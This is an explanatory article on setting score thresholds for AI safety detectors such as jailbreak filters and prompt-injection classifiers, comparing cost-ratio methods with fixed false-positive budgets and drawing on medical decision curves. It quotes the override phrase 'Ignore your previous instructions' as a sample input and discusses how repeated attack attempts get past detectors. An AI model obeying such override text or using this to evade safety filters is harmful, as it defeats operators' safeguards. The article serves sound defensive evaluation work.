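# Setting thresholds in AI safety evaluations when the costs of errors are unknown: cost ratios and fixed false positive budgets

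## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety detector is a program that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and gives each one a score, which is higher the more it resembles something harmful. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use detectors as a second line of defence, in addition to the caution the main model learned in training. The threshold is the score at which the system acts on an input or output, and where to set it depends on how bad it is to let something harmful through and how bad it is to stop something harmless. In AI safety, people can seldom put figures on both. Some estimate the two costs anyway and calculate a threshold from them. Others fix a false alarm rate they can accept and measure how much the detector catches within it.

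### What detectors look for

A jailbreak filter looks for prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. A prompt-injection detector looks for instructions planted in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, to make the model serve someone else's purpose. One program can do both jobs. Meta's small open detector, described in *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, does so and counts a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. A content classifier has the broader task of sorting text or images by type of objectionable material. OpenAI's moderation service for developers scores each input from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and graphic violence.

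Almost any threshold would separate the clearest cases. In Meta's developer examples for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a prompt that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions" and goes on to ask for something unsafe scores 1.000. Inputs that score in between are harder to classify. OpenAI's documentation shows a still from a war film with a violence score above 0.8. The score alone can't determine whether to block the image, because that depends on whether the service is a film archive or a homework helper for children. A score of 0.8 also doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm. For many detectors it is only a position on a scale, and someone has to check against labelled examples how often inputs with that score are harmful.

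### False alarms and misses

A detector with a threshold can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless input, which is a false alarm (or false positive), or it can pass a harmful one, which is a miss. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal of a dangerous request may trigger a false alarm because the refusal discusses the danger. Injection detectors also raise false alarms on manuals and how-to pages, which are full of innocent commands.

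Two rates describe how often each error happens. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the remaining harmful inputs are misses. Machine-learning researchers often call the TPR "recall", and doctors call it "sensitivity". Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, and lowering it does the reverse. An operating point is a threshold together with the FPR and TPR it produces.

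A TPR is nearly useless on its own, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested several detectors on systems that fetch documents and pass them to a language model. Two of them had similar TPRs: ProtectAI's public classifier caught 88.8% of the attacks, and Meta's earlier Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0%. But ProtectAI's classifier flagged 7% of the harmless inputs, while Meta's flagged 69%.

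Someone also has to decide which examples to label "harmful". In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. They checked the harm labels in two standard datasets by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track real harm. They therefore treat their TPR as the share of attack prompts detected, not the share of harmful answers prevented. A detector can have a high TPR even if most of the attacks it stops would have failed anyway.

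### A made-up detector

A hypothetical detector screens 1,000,000 prompts in a day, 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless. The prevalence, or share of inputs that are harmful, is therefore 0.1%. The operator is considering three thresholds. The strictest gives an FPR of 0.1% and catches 40% of the harmful prompts, the middle one gives 1% and catches 70%, and the loosest gives 5% and catches 90%.

| FPR | TPR | False alarms a day | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | Precision |
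|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 999 | 400 | 600 | 28.6% |
| 1% | 70% | 9,990 | 700 | 300 | 6.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 49,950 | 900 | 100 | 1.8% |

The last column is precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. At the strictest threshold, the detector flags 999 harmless prompts and 400 harmful ones, so its precision is 400 out of 1,399, or 28.6%. In the middle row, 700 of 10,690 flags are correct. In the bottom row, 900 of 50,850 are correct, so a reviewer would read about 56 flags for each real attack.

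The detector's 1% FPR is good by many standards, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. At that ratio, 1% of the harmless prompts is about ten times as many as all the harmful prompts combined. Tehabsim and colleagues make the same point about jailbreak detectors: even a modest FPR becomes a burden when most of the traffic is harmless.

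Precision changes with the traffic even if the detector does not. Suppose a laboratory tests the same detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. At an FPR of 1%, it would get 700 catches and 10 false alarms, a precision of 98.6%. Precision is this high only because harmful prompts are five hundred times as common in the test set as in the operator's traffic, so 98.6% would be far too high a forecast for that service. FPR and TPR do not depend on the proportion of harmful to harmless prompts, because each is calculated within one group. They can still shift if the harmless prompts are of a different sort or attackers change their methods.

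### The whole curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives one operating point, and plotting TPR against FPR for all possible thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect detector would reach the top left corner, where it catches every attack and raises no false alarms. A detector that flagged inputs at random, with any fixed probability, would sit on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. In the tests on document-fetching systems, Llama Guard 3 1B, a general safety classifier not built to spot injections, fell close to the diagonal. It caught 43.7% of the attacks and flagged 45.9% of the harmless inputs.

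Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it, called the AUROC (or sometimes just AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) computes it this way and counts a tie as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Researchers like the AUROC because it lets them measure how well a detector ranks inputs without first choosing a threshold.

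That independence is useful when a threshold is badly chosen. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) compared Prompt Guard 2 with a rival detector, PIGuard, each at its default threshold. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 13.6% of the attacks and PIGuard caught 35.6%, but Prompt Guard 2 had the higher AUROC, 0.931 against 0.853. The paper attributes Prompt Guard 2's low detection rate to a badly placed operating point, since its default threshold flagged only 0.08% of harmless inputs. That explanation is plausible, but showing which detector is better at strict settings would require comparing them at the same FPR.

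The AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. If one joins the made-up detector's three points and the two corners of the plot with straight lines, the area comes to about 0.94. Some 96% of that area lies to the right of the 5% mark, where the detector would be raising more than 49,950 false alarms a day. The part of the curve that matters to the operator hardly registers in the total. Meta's figures for its own detectors show how much can hide there. On a private test set in English, the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 and the larger version of the second 0.998, a difference most readers would pass over. With the threshold set so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, the first caught 21.2% of the attacks and the second 97.5%. (Meta's accompanying paper, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, prints 0.98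 for the newer model where the model card has 0.998. One of the two is presumably a slip. If the paper were right, the detector that caught more than four times as many attacks would have the lower AUROC.)

### Two ways to choose a row

One way to choose among the table's three thresholds is to decide how bad each kind of error is and pick the row with the smallest total. Suppose the operator judges one miss to be as bad as 100 false alarms. Counted in false alarms, the daily total is then 60,999 for the top row (999 false alarms, plus 600 misses at 100 each), 39,990 for the middle row and 59,950 for the bottom row, so the middle row is best. The number 100 is the cost ratio, written *r*, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Using it to choose a threshold is called cost-sensitive thresholding, and when scores are trustworthy probabilities, a formula due to Charles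 Elkan gives the threshold directly from *r*. With a ratio of 10, the top row would have had the smallest total, and with 1,000, the bottom row. An operator who can't say whether letting one dangerous prompt through is ten times or a thousand times as bad as annoying one innocent user therefore can't rule out any of the three rows.

The other approach starts from false alarms alone. An operator whose staff can review about 11,000 flagged prompts a day can handle the middle row but not the bottom one, and can work this out without deciding how bad a miss would be. The operator fixes the FPR, sets the threshold to match, and reports what the detector catches. This has the same form as the Neyman–Pearson rule in classical statistics, which caps the rate of one kind of error and then minimizes the rate of the other.

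Anthropic's jailbreak filter is an example of a fixed false positive budget. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two systems by setting each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then paying testers to attack them. This method doesn't require an estimate of the harm a successful jailbreak would do, but it does require a judgment about how a false alarm affects the user, which depends on what happens after a flag. In a later version, a first detector that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate detector, and only the second can refuse. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first detector can raise more false alarms because its flags lead to further checking rather than refusal. In one such set-up it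 flagged about 10% of all traffic, which would be far too high if every flag meant a refusal.

This second practice has no settled name. Most sources write "recall at" some fixed FPR, as Meta does with "Recall @ 1% FPR". Tehabsim and colleagues speak of a "false-positive budget" and use 1% and 5%. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), a study of how to detect changes in the kind of attack in streams of prompts, sets "caps" on its alarm rates before the final test. The budget can also limit something other than the FPR. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared detectors guarding AI agents by setting each threshold so that the agents lost 3% of their usefulness, then counting the attacks that still succeeded. This report uses *anchor budget* to mean an FPR fixed in advance at which the TPR is reported.

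### Choosing for oneself and reporting to others

An operator sets a threshold for one service. They can sample their own traffic, they know whether a flag means a refusal or a second look, and they need a single number to put in the software. A researcher or vendor who publishes an evaluation can't choose one threshold for all their readers, who may run a coding agent or a children's chatbot, with different prompts, prevalence and stakes.

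The author can help readers apply the results to their own setting by reporting TPR at a stated FPR. Readers can then combine these rates with their own volume and prevalence to work out a table like the one above. Precision is less useful for this because it changes with prevalence, as the tidy test set showed. Reporting TPR at several FPR budgets is more helpful than reporting it at one, since a reader who can tolerate an FPR of only 0.1% learns little from a result at 5%.

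In its developer information for its moderation model, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, measured on datasets available in September 2024. This figure doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it depends on how common harmful items were in the test data, because precision does. Developers who use the scores still have to choose thresholds. OpenAI tells them to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block, and warns that policies based on the scores may need adjusting when it updates the model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum called *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one user asks how to pick a threshold for sexual content and whether 50% means pornography or a short skirt. Another suggests that OpenAI publish the threshold behind its own flags, because developers otherwise have to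 guess.

Results reported at a full set of anchor budgets may still not hold on the reader's own data. If a detector catches 70% at an FPR of 1% on the author's data, the threshold that flagged 1% of the author's harmless prompts may flag a different share of the reader's. Meta warns in its model card that a different mix of inputs can affect detection, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on hand-picked harmless prompts often exceeded their budget on prompts from real users. A reader who wants an FPR of 1% has to reset the threshold on their own traffic, and the detector may then catch more or less than 70%.

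## Theory: deriving a threshold from a cost ratio

The sum used to pick the middle row at a cost ratio of 100 is a special case of a general rule, which Elkan (2001) set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any choice between two classes. The rule starts from the cost of each possible outcome. Costs can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as they are all in the same unit.

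### The cost matrix

A detector can pass an input or flag it, and the input can be harmless or harmful, so there are four outcomes. Elkan writes the cost of choosing class *i* when the truth is class *j* as cᵢⱼ. With 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful, the matrix is:

| | Input is harmless | Input is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | c₀₀ | c₀₁ (a miss) |
| Flag | c₁₀ (a false alarm) | c₁₁ |

Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions, c₁₀ > c₀₀ and c₀₁ > c₁₁, require each error to cost more than the correct decision on the same kind of input. If a false alarm cost no more than correctly passing a harmless input, but a miss still cost more than a catch, the best policy would be to flag everything. If only the second condition failed, the best policy would be to pass everything. This happens when a service logs its flags but never acts on them, because a catch leaves it no better off than a miss. In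 both cases, one row of the matrix costs no more than the other for either kind of input, so a detector can't improve on the fixed policy.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a particular input is harmful. Flagging it costs (1 − p)c₁₀ + p·c₁₁ on average, and passing it costs (1 − p)c₀₀ + p·c₀₁. The operator should flag the input if the first sum is no larger than the second. The threshold p∗ is the probability at which the two are equal:

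(1 − p∗)(c₁₀ − c₀₀) = p∗(c₀₁ − c₁₁)

Solving for p∗ gives Elkan's formula:

p∗ = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁)

If correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold reduces to c₁₀ / (c₁₀ + c₀₁), which is 1/(1 + *r*). When the two errors are equally bad, the operator should flag anything more likely than not to be harmful. The threshold falls to 9.1% at *r* = 10, 0.99% at *r* = 100, and 0.1% at *r* = 1,000. The operator can therefore be right to stop an input that is almost certainly harmless, just as a bank can be right to hold a large card payment that is probably genuine.

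The short form also holds when correct decisions have a cost, provided *r* is the extra cost of a miss over a catch, divided by the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct pass. The threshold depends on the four entries of the matrix only through this ratio. Suppose every flag takes up a reviewer's time, at a cost of 1 whether or not the input is harmful, and a miss costs 100. A miss then costs 99 more than a catch, so *r* is 99 and the threshold is exactly 1%.

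*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives a hospital example of the rule. Of 1,000 people waiting for a COVID-19 test, 100 have the disease, and overlooking one of them costs 19 times as much as testing a healthy person, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Among the 200 people with a high fever, 80 are infected (40%). Among the other 800, 20 are infected (2.5%). The rule therefore selects only the people with a high fever. This produces 120 false alarms at a cost of 1 each and 20 misses at 19 each, for a total of 500. Selecting everyone would cost 900, and selecting nobody would cost 1,900.

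Elkan warns that people often fill in the cost matrix inconsistently, and gives a well-known dataset of German loan applicants as an example. Its published matrix puts the cost of refusing a good customer at 1, the cost of lending to a bad one at 5, and the cost of either correct decision at 0. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. With one customer in each of the four cells, the bank gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends up 4 poorer. With four good customers who all get loans, it ends up 4 richer. The difference is 8, but the published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. This mistake doesn't affect the threshold. Under either the published matrix or a corrected one, the bank should refuse anyone with at least a one-in-six chance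 of default, because the correction changes the cost for each good customer by the same amount whether the bank lends or refuses. But the mistake would mislead a bank that used the totals to compare one year's customers with the next year's.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

The p in the formula is the probability of harm in the operator's own traffic. Developers often train detectors on sets with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains, and a score that is a correct probability for the training mix is then much too high for the service. Elkan gives a correction. If p is correct where a share b of inputs is harmful, the probability where the share is b′ is:

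p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

This is Bayes' rule, which is simpler in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). The operator multiplies the odds by b′/(1 − b′) and divides them by b/(1 − b). Suppose developers trained the made-up detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and it gives a prompt a score of 0.9. The odds of harm are 9 to 1 in the training mix. In traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, they are 9 to 999, so the probability of harm is about 0.9%.

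The correction greatly changes the threshold. At *r* = 100, the operator should flag prompts whose true probability of harm is at least 0.99%, which corresponds to raw scores of about 0.91 and above. An operator who applied the 0.99% threshold to the raw scores would flag prompts whose true probability of harm was as low as one in 100,000, as if a miss were nearly 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

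The formula is valid only if the proportion of harmful inputs has changed but the harmful and harmless inputs each still look like those in the old population. When attackers switch to a new technique, the harmful inputs look different, and adjusting for prevalence cannot correct for this.

Many developers instead build the cost ratio into training by changing the proportions of the two classes. Elkan also showed that, for a learning method that uses a threshold of 0.5, the correct adjustment is to multiply the number of harmless examples by 1/*r*, which at *r* = 100 means keeping one in a hundred. But he recommends training on the data as they are and moving the threshold afterwards, because he found that rebalancing has little effect on what Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, reports a consistent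 result. In the one domain where he compared them, resampling the data, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve. Moving the threshold is the only one of the three that doesn't require retraining.

### The same choice on the ROC curve

An operator can also find the cheapest threshold without any probabilities, from the ROC curve. Counted in false alarms, the average cost per input is:

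(1 − prevalence) × FPR + prevalence × *r* × (1 − TPR)

All operating points with the same average cost lie on a straight line. To stay on it, an increase in FPR that adds (1 − prevalence) × ΔFPR to the cost must come with an increase in TPR that saves prevalence × *r* × ΔTPR. Setting the two equal gives the slope:

ΔTPR / ΔFPR = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) / *r*

Higher lines with this slope have lower costs, so the best operating point is on the highest of these lines that still touches the curve. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2026) derives the same slope from a cap on total cost.

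At a prevalence of 0.1%, the cost line has a slope of 999/*r*. Loosening the made-up detector's threshold to raise its FPR from 0.1% to 1% increases TPR by 30 percentage points for 0.9 points of FPR, a slope of about 33. Loosening it again to reach an FPR of 5% adds 20 points of TPR for 4 points of FPR, a slope of 5. Each step is worth taking if its slope is greater than the cost line's. At *r* = 10, the cost line's slope is 99.9, so neither step is worth taking. At *r* = 100, it is 9.99, so only the first step is. At *r* = 1,000, it is about 1, so both are.

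When a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the ROC curve and the formula give the same threshold. The slope of the curve at a given score is the frequency of that score among harmful inputs divided by its frequency among harmless ones, and Bayes' rule converts that ratio into a probability of harm. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) prove in *Threshold Choice Methods* that, for a perfectly calibrated model, the threshold calculated from the costs always gives the lowest cost.

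### Three cost ratios compared

The table gives the daily cost of each threshold for the made-up detector, in units of one false alarm.

| Operating point | *r* = 10 | *r* = 100 | *r* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 0.1%, TPR 40% | **6,999** | 60,999 | 600,999 |
| FPR 1%, TPR 70% | 12,990 | **39,990** | 309,990 |
| FPR 5%, TPR 90% | 50,950 | 59,950 | **149,950** |

If an operator chose the strictest threshold because they believed *r* was 10, when it was really 1,000, the total cost would be 600,999 instead of 149,950, or four times the best available. The opposite mistake, choosing for 1,000 when *r* is really 10, would cost 50,950 instead of 6,999. That is about seven times the best available, but the added cost is much smaller, equivalent to about 44,000 false alarms compared with about 451,000 for the first mistake. In this table, the middle threshold costs only about twice as much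 as the best choice at either extreme.

Small errors in *r* often don't change which threshold is best. With only these three thresholds, the middle one has the lowest cost for any ratio between about 30 and 200, so an operator who guessed 50 when the true ratio was 150 would still choose it.

### The case for the method

If the costs are right and the scores are calibrated, no other threshold on the same score has a lower expected cost. The total expected cost is a sum over inputs, and the rule minimizes it by choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each input.

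Writing down a cost ratio also makes the trade-off explicit. Any threshold implies some weighting of misses against false alarms, even if the person who set it never thought about costs. Once an operator has written down *r* = 100, a colleague who thinks that is too low can object and recalculate the table with their own number.

The method also adjusts to changes in the amount of harmful traffic. Suppose *r* is 10 and an attack campaign raises the number of harmful prompts from 1,000 to 10,000 out of a million daily prompts. The strictest threshold, which previously had the lowest cost, now costs 60,990, while the middle one costs 39,900. The operator should loosen the detector until the campaign ends. An operator holding the FPR at 0.1% would have no reason to change the threshold, because that rule doesn't depend on prevalence.

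### What the method requires

The hardest requirement to meet is knowing the costs. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, writes that relative costs are "typically extremely difficult to determine", even in fields like financial services where one might expect it to be easy. He describes two popular ways around the problem, and thinks both are almost certainly inappropriate because people choose them for convenience. The first treats the two errors as equally costly. The second makes the cost of an error inversely proportional to the size of the class, so that errors on a rare class count for more. Neither considers how much damage a harmful prompt does, and for the made-up detector they lead to opposite extremes. With equal costs, the operator should switch the detector off, since passing everything costs 1,000 a day and even the strictest threshold costs 1,599. With costs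 in inverse proportion to class size, *r* is 999 and the loosest threshold has the lowest cost.

The formula also needs scores that are calibrated probabilities. Elkan gives naive Bayes as an example of a method that doesn't produce them. This simple classifier treats each feature of an input as independent evidence, and it usually ranks inputs well but gives scores too close to 0 or 1. Suppose an overconfident detector gives a score of 0.1% to a prompt that has a 5% chance of being harmful. At *r* = 100 the operator should flag the prompt, because passing it has an expected cost of 5 and flagging it has an expected cost of 0.95. But the prompt passes, because its score is below the formula's threshold of 0.99%.

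Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show how much this can matter by comparing a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on the same data. The naive Bayes model ranked cases better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67. But it had the higher loss, 0.328 against 0.231, when they treated the scores as probabilities, set thresholds directly from them, and averaged over an even spread of relative costs. When they used only the ranking to set thresholds, the naive Bayes model's loss fell to 0.188 and the tree's rose slightly to 0.248.

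An operator can recalibrate a detector with labelled examples, or follow Elkan's advice for naive Bayes and test different thresholds on data to find the best one. Both methods need enough examples with scores near the threshold. At *r* = 1,000 the threshold is 0.1%, and 10,000 labelled inputs with scores near that value would include only about ten harmful ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that recalibrating on a small or biased sample can make the probabilities worse.

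Prevalence matters whichever way the operator finds the threshold, because it affects both the ROC slope and any calibrated probability. An operator who estimates prevalence at 0.1% when it is really 1% makes the slope about ten times too steep, which has the same effect as understating *r* by a factor of ten. Prevalence is hard to estimate when the detector is the only tool for finding harmful inputs, because the count omits the inputs it misses.

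Finally, the costs must be the same for every input, or the operator must know how they vary. In Elkan's credit card example, they vary with the size of the payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a genuine one loses it $20, approving a genuine one earns it 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses it the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%, so no single threshold is right for both.

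Harmful prompts vary in the same way, but they don't have dollar amounts. If half of them were requests for spam, with a cost ratio of 10, and half were requests for help with a weapon, with a ratio of 1,000, a single threshold would have to use the average of 505. It would flag far too many prompts that at worst might be about spam and too few that might be about weapons. Elkan's notice *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001) describes a method he developed with Bianca Zadrozny for such cases. The method estimates both the probability and the cost for each new example, but it has to learn the costs from past examples with recorded costs.

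Costs can also depend on how many errors have already happened. In the hospital example, Shifman Abukasis and colleagues then suppose there are only 100 test kits for the 200 people with a fever. If the hospital tests 100 of these people at random, it can expect to find 40 of the infected, and the total cost rises from 500 to 1,200. A rule that selects 80 people, 60 of them infected, costs only 780, although it is the worse rule when kits are unlimited. Repeated attacks cause a similar problem for misses. If an attacker tries ten versions of a request and the detector independently stops each one with 70% probability, at least one gets through 97% of the time, and still 65% of the time if the detector stops each with 90% probability. If a single success gives the attacker everything they wanted, the harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of misses, so a fixed cost per miss misstates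 it.

### When nobody knows the cost ratio

Holte and Drummond point out in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves* that comparing detectors is straightforward when costs and prevalence are known. When these are unknown, they recommend displaying performance across the whole range of possible conditions. They had earlier introduced the cost curve, a graph for this purpose, in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*.

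The horizontal axis of a cost curve combines the cost ratio and the prevalence into one number between 0 and 1, which is prevalence × *r* divided by (prevalence × *r* + 1 − prevalence). The vertical axis is the expected cost, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each point on a ROC plot becomes a straight line from the detector's FPR on the left edge, where only false alarms matter, to its miss rate on the right edge, where only misses matter. For the made-up detector, the middle threshold's line runs from 1% to 30%, and the loosest threshold's line runs from 5% to 10%. The lowest line at any position shows which threshold has the lowest expected cost there, and the gap between lines shows how much the choice matters. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, add that the graph can display confidence intervals and whether the difference between two classifiers is statistically significant, which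 is hard to do on a ROC plot.

For the made-up detector, the lowest line changes at ratios of about 30 and 200. An operator who is sure only that *r* lies somewhere between 40 and 150 can stop there, because the middle threshold is cheapest throughout that range. With a range of 10 to 1,000, the graph shows only what each choice could cost. (Decision curve analysis in medicine is a related graph, and reading the ranges backwards, from a chosen threshold to the ratios that would justify it, gives its implied cost ratio.)

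When the cost ratio is unknown, another option is to average performance over many possible ratios and report a single number. Hand and Anagnostopoulos describe this as a common strategy when nobody has fixed the threshold at the time of the evaluation, with each threshold weighted by how likely someone is to use it. Hand's 2009 paper shows that the AUROC is an average of this kind with peculiar weights, although it seems to avoid the question of costs entirely.

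The argument runs as follows. Let c be the cost of a miss as a share of the two costs added together, so that c = *r*/(1 + *r*). Let b be the prevalence, and let h and g be how common a particular score is among harmful and harmless inputs. That score is the best threshold for the value of c at which moving it slightly changes nothing, which is where c·b·h = (1 − c)(1 − b)g. Now average the lowest achievable loss over all thresholds, weighting each by how common that score is in the whole traffic, bh + (1 − b)g. The loss at each threshold is c·b × (miss rate) + (1 − c)(1 − b) × FPR, and multiplying it by the weight gives b(1 − b) × (g × miss rate + h × FPR). Added up over all scores, each of the two terms in the last bracket is the chance that a random harmless input outscores a random harmful one, or 1 − AUROC. The average is therefore 2b(1 − b)(1 − AUROC). (This version assumes a smooth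 ROC curve with no dents.)

Hand objects that the weights depend on how the detector distributes its scores. Two detectors guarding the same service get different weights, even though a miss is equally serious whichever detector makes it. He compares this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height. For the made-up detector, about 95% of all inputs score below the loosest threshold. On any concave ROC curve through its three points, even looser thresholds are best only for cost ratios of about 200 or more. Its AUROC therefore puts roughly 95% of the weight on ratios that high, although nobody chose that weighting.

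Hand's alternative, the H measure, averages the lowest achievable loss using the same weights for every detector. By default, the weights follow the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetrical over c and peaks where the two errors cost the same. Hand advises researchers who have their own views about the costs to choose weights that reflect them, and to report the default version as well so that others can compare results. The default removes the inconsistency but suits safety work badly, because it gives about 95% of the weight to ratios between 1/10 and 10, 2.3% to ratios above 10, and only 0.03% to ratios above 100. A detector could score well on it and still do poorly throughout the range that matters to an operator worried about dangerous misuse.

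Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri defended the AUROC in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* and, at greater length, in *Threshold Choice Methods*. They accept that Hand's weights depend on the classifier, but attribute this to his assumption that operators always find the best threshold for their costs. Operators may instead use only the ranking and flag a share of inputs equal to c. If all values of c from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the expected loss under this rule is b(1 − b)(1 − 2 × AUROC) + 1/3. This loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the cost weights are the same for every detector, so AUROC is a consistent measure for operators who set thresholds this way.

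Both results are mathematically sound, but they assume different operators. The operator in the reply hardly resembles one in safety work. At *r* = 100, c is 99%, so the rule would flag 99% of all traffic even at a prevalence of 0.1%. The paper's second version of the rule accounts for prevalence but flags too little. Applied to the made-up detector, with straight lines between its points, it would catch about 18% of the harmful prompts, and its cost would be roughly twice that of the middle threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves recommend AUROC mainly where the scores are unreliable and there is too little data to find the best thresholds from the ROC curve. For well-calibrated scores they prefer the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome.

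An operator can also average over their own beliefs about *r*, but the result can depend on which cost they hold fixed. Suppose they think 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally likely. If they hold the cost of a false alarm fixed and let the cost of a miss vary, averaging across the rows of the table gives a cost equivalent to 222,999 false alarms for the strictest threshold, 120,990 for the middle one and 86,950 for the loosest, so the loosest is best. If they instead hold the cost of a miss fixed, a false alarm costs a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of a miss, and the averages are about 637, 670 and 1,948 misses. The strictest threshold is now best, although the three ratios and their probabilities are the same. To average sensibly, the operator has to know the size of at least one of the two costs as well as a range for their ratio.

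## How cost ratios have been obtained in practice

Researchers in medicine and criminal justice tried to put a number on *r* long before AI safety detectors existed. Some asked the people who make the decision or live with its results, and others assumed a value. Their values vary widely, even in fields where researchers can count outcomes such as cancers or murders.

### Decision curves in medicine

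Doctors seldom think in cost ratios, but they can often say how likely cancer would have to be for a biopsy to be worth doing. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) use such answers to infer how someone weighs the two errors. (Elkin is not the Elkan of the threshold formula.) They call the lowest probability of disease at which a person would choose treatment the threshold probability. This is p∗ in Elkan's formula, which can be solved for the cost ratio once the doctor has supplied p∗.

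Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That is a risk threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The method then scores a test by its net benefit:

net benefit = prevalence × TPR − (1 − prevalence) × FPR × w

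Here *w* is the odds at the threshold probability, so it equals 1/*r*. The first term is the number of cancers found per person tested. The second subtracts the false alarms, converted into an equivalent number of cancers. In the guide's hypothetical example, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a test catches 40% of those cancers at an FPR of 10%. Out of 100 men, it finds 4 cancers and causes 9 unnecessary biopsies. At nine to one, the 9 biopsies offset one cancer, so the net benefit is 3 per 100, or 0.03. Doing no biopsies has a net benefit of zero by definition, and doing a biopsy on everyone also has a net benefit of zero here, because the 90 unnecessary biopsies offset the 10 cancers found.

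A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues argue that nobody has to choose a single one, because researchers can recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across all the preferences a reasonable doctor or patient might hold. For prostate biopsy, they stop the graph at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before doing a biopsy. They also think a threshold below 2% or 3% would be hard to justify, because the procedure is painful and can cause sepsis. A threshold that low might be plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer.

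The result can depend on the range of thresholds chosen. By the formula, the hypothetical test beats both simple policies only for thresholds between about 7% and 31%, or cost ratios from about 13.5 down to 2.25. A doctor with a threshold of 5% should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

Measured quantities can sometimes determine the threshold. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug's benefit equals its harm for a patient with a 10% risk, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A clinical trial could measure the risk reduction and the side effect rate, so the only judgment needed would be that the two harms are equally bad.

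Many published ranges are less well justified. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds from 5% to 20%, chosen to be above the usual rate of bleeding after the operation (0.8% to 3.5%) and below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. The upper limit is a judgment about harm, but the lower limit only reflects how common bleeding is, so a cautious surgeon might still act at 3%. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* uses 5% to 30%, described as the range where a general practitioner can't make a confident recommendation from examination alone. The two ranges correspond to cost ratios of 4 to 19 and about 2.3 to 19.

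Some users of decision curve analysis doubt that the cost ratio has a true value. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as "typically subjective" and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, states that in most applications the underlying gains and losses are unknown and impossible to measure.

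### How far patients and professionals differ

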